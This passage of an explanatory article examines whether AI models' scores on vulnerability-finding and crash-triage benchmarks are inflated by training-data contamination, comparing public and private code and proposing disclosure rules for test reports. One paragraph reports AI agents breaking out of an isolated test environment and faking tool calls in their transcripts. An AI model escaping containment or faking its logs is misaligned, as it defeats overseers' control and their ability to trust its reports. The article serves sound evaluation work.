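| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 59% | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 52% | 46% |

The drop was statistically significant only for o3-mini's F1 and recall and for GPT-4o's recall, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. They suggest the models may have seen the vulnerable code before anyone reported the bug. But seeing faulty code that nobody has marked as faulty doesn't reveal the answer. They also suggest recent code may resemble the training data because programmers now write some of it with AI assistants.

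A simpler explanation is that the dividing date, the start of 2023, is too early. Every model's cutoff is at least nine months later, and only one of the 19 newer vulnerabilities has a record from 2024. At least 18 of these supposedly unseen vulnerabilities were public before the cutoffs of both Claude models. Success rates did fall most for the two models with the earliest cutoffs, as expected if the models relied on memory, but o3-mini found 9 of the 19 and would have matched its success rate on the older vulnerabilities by finding five more.

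### Missing memory or unfamiliar code?

A model may do worse on private code because it doesn't remember the bugs, because it doesn't know the project, or because the bugs are harder. Dozono and colleagues describe their comparison as strong evidence that contamination inflates scores, but their own caveats support a weaker conclusion. They acknowledge that Teamscale is a single system and could be an outlier, with unusually complex vulnerabilities or a subject that is hard for models. They also used one programming language and one prompt, and gave the models only part of each project.

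SWE-bench Pro has the same problem. Two models appear in both of its 2025 score tables. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort solved 41.8% of the public problems and 15.7% of the commercial ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. The problems are general programming tasks, including new features, and later models may score very differently.

Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of company codebases. If the copyleft licences did keep the public projects out of the training data, difficulty must explain most of the drop. If they didn't, memorisation could explain part of it. The scores fit either account. The researchers did not report scores on the held-out problems, which they are keeping to check whether later models have overfitted to the public set.

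Testers could separate the causes better by adding a third group, public bugs fixed after the model's training cutoff. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Bugs | Can the model remember the fix? | Can it know the project? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, fixed before the cutoff | Yes | Yes | 70% |
| Public, fixed after the cutoff | No | Yes | 60% |
| Private | No | No | 45% |

A tester who compared only the old public bugs with the private ones would see a gap of 25 points and might attribute all of it to memory. Including the new public bugs suggests that 10 points come from remembering fixes and 15 from unfamiliar or harder code, assuming the old and new public bugs are equally hard. To learn whether the private bugs are harder, the tester could ask developers who know neither codebase to diagnose a sample from each group.

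No published study seems to have compared crash diagnosis on public and private C or C++ code. The nearest evidence is an earlier study, cited by Dozono and colleagues, that tested how well models complete and summarise code. It found no significant difference between open and closed code in C#, but a significant drop on closed code in C++. Those tasks don't depend on recalling a known bug, so the C++ result suggests that models can do worse on private code for reasons unrelated to leaked answers.

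### Closed source with public updates

Information about bugs in closed-source code can still be public. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, but it distributes the compiled programs and regular updates to them. Anyone can compare a program before and after a security update to find out what Microsoft fixed.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* uses such comparisons to determine when Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. The researchers gave agents 12 components from a December 2025 version of Windows, without source code or hints, and asked them to find bugs that crash the system. They identified 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed in that version over the following nine months.

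Seven models produced 248 findings, counting a bug once for each model that found it. For 27 of these findings (11%), a fix may have been public before the model's training cutoff, or before the model's release if the company had published no cutoff. This is an upper limit on how many findings the models could have taken from public fixes, since a model may not have learned from a fix it could have seen.

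For the four models with published cutoffs, the odds of finding a bug fixed after the cutoff were 0.92 times the odds for a bug fixed before it. That is close to no difference, but the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 1.83, so the models could have had about twice the odds of finding bugs fixed before the cutoff, which may have been in their training data.

The benchmark also contains a rare direct test of crash triage. A judge running on GPT-6 Sol reads an agent's explanation of a bug and evidence from replayed crashes, then decides whether the explanation fits the crash, whether the bug is a duplicate and how serious it is. The researchers checked its severity judgments on 30 public reports of Windows and other kernel vulnerabilities from 2020 to 2026, and 95.2% of its answers matched the vendor's impact label.

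This score comes from public bugs with published labels, so the judge could have remembered some of the answers. It is also based on only 30 reports, each judged nine times. In 19 of the 30, an attacker gains higher privileges, so a judge that always gave that answer would have scored 63%.

The duplicate test is cleaner because agents produced new crashes for it. The judge correctly grouped all 48 crashes from ten bugs, while comparing crash stacks split them into 20 groups. But the researchers did not test the judge on different bugs with similar crashes. In the main experiment, human reviewers changed 10 of the judge's 334 verdicts. Most of the reports it judged there concerned bugs whose fixes the models could not have seen, so this result is better evidence of how the judge handles new crashes.

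Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that the company's system of over 100 AI agents found all 21 bugs that Microsoft had planted in StorageDrive, a private driver used in interviews for security researchers. It did so in one run without a false alarm. The result is encouraging, but with 21 bugs the true success rate could be as low as about 84%, and planted bugs may not resemble real ones. Job candidates have also seen the driver, although Microsoft says nobody has published it.

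The same system rediscovered 96% of 28 past bugs in one Windows component and all 7 in another. These figures are weaker evidence about unseen bugs because Microsoft had already fixed the bugs in public updates and built the agents by studying past CVEs and their patches. Microsoft warns that the results don't predict how many future bugs the system will find.

### What private tests cost

Real private bugs are scarce. Dozono and colleagues assembled only 35 from Teamscale, a large product with more than ten years of history. All 35 come from one team with a consistent coding style, so even a much larger set from Teamscale would show little about other companies' software.

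Writing new private programs is possible but takes a lot of expert work. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a test of reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does. The test's 19 programs average about 17,000 lines and took more than 5,000 hours of expert work, or over 260 hours each. Easier alternatives failed because an agent could reconstruct a program derived from public code in ten minutes for about $2, and agents solved small new programs almost perfectly.

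Those 19 programs yielded 1,572 questions. A crash-triage test could similarly ask about each bug's duplicates, root cause and severity. But answers about the same program tend to be right or wrong together, so extra questions reduce the margin of error much less than extra programs would.

Running the test can also expose the private code. To test a commercial model, a company usually has to send its code to the model's provider, which may keep the code and train a later model on it. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million test samples from 263 datasets by entering them into the web interfaces of closed models. Dozono and colleagues used only providers under contract with CQSE, but do not give the contract terms.

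The answers are at greater risk than the code. Testers can keep the answer key private by marking the results by hand or with a local program, but if they ask a commercial model to compare each explanation with the real fix, they send both to the company that runs it. If the company trains its next model on them, that model could have an advantage when the same test is used again.

Secrecy also limits who can repeat the work. Dozono and colleagues did not publish TS-Vuls because it is CQSE's property and because publishing it would make it useless for measuring contamination, but they offer it to individual research groups on request. Deng and colleagues analyzed failures in detail only for the public problems, to avoid leaking the commercial ones, so readers can't see why models failed on the commercial code, where they did worst.

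### What should the report disclose?

Outsiders who can't inspect a test depend on the tester's description. Angulo and colleagues propose a four-field form to accompany every published score. The examples in the table are for an imaginary test on private crashes.

| Field | What the tester reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | Scores for named groups, with the number of items and margin of error for each | Fix on the crash stack, 31 of 40 right; fix elsewhere, 12 of 35 right |
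| Elicitation budget | The agent software and version, the limits, and the number of attempts | One attempt per crash, with a $5 limit |
| Contamination controls | For each of the five kinds: controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable | Derivative: controlled, because the fixes never left the company. Distributional: not controlled |
| Regeneration | Whether the tester has published a method for making new items | No method published |

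"Unknown" is a legitimate answer, but the form asks for the reason, which shows whether the tester could have checked and didn't.

The strictest requirement is that something outside the test environment must monitor its boundary. Without this, the tester can't claim to have controlled the risk that an agent finds answers during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. Investigators estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked tool calls, so the tester can't rely on an agent's log to prove that the isolation held.

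Angulo and colleagues tested their categories before recommending the form. Their two outside readers went through 41 published documents and recorded whether each one reported the information in eight categories: the five kinds of contamination and the other three fields. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which adjusts for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The researchers used a weighted version, which counts a disagreement between "fully reported" and "partly reported" as smaller than one between "fully reported" and "absent". On the 29 documents in the main comparison, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight categories, with a median of 0.21. One reader who repeated some of the work scored 0.84 against their own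 earlier answers.

Low kappa values can be misleading when nearly every answer is the same. If two people each mark 90% of documents "absent" at random, they will agree on 82% of them and still have a kappa of 0. For derivative contamination, the readers agreed on 79% of documents and kappa was 0.00, mainly because almost none of the documents mentioned it.

Rarity doesn't explain the disagreement about strata or about answers found during the test, because a second measure, less sensitive to rare answers, was also below the standard the researchers had set in advance. In 10 of the 18 remaining disagreements about answers found during a test, the readers differed over whether the category applied. Sending both readers the same clarification didn't resolve this. The researchers have since added explicit rules to the form but haven't tested them.

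The trial shows that outsiders may read the same report differently, but it didn't test the form in its intended use, where the tester filling it in already knows which agent ran and whether the network was off. Reporting still clearly needs to improve, since only 13% of the 38 documents in the final count fully reported the elicitation budget and none addressed all five kinds of contamination.

Readers also can't detect a false statement from the form alone. A report on a private test should therefore include who selected and marked the bugs, how many candidates they rejected, whether they sell the system under test, and which providers have already received the code and on what terms. Also testing the same model on public bugs would give readers a result they could repeat.

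A company could go further by letting an outside evaluator run the test on its premises. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and answers before the first run, then release the full set after retiring the test. Readers could then confirm that the company hadn't changed the test after seeing the scores, but they couldn't judge the quality of the bugs until the release.
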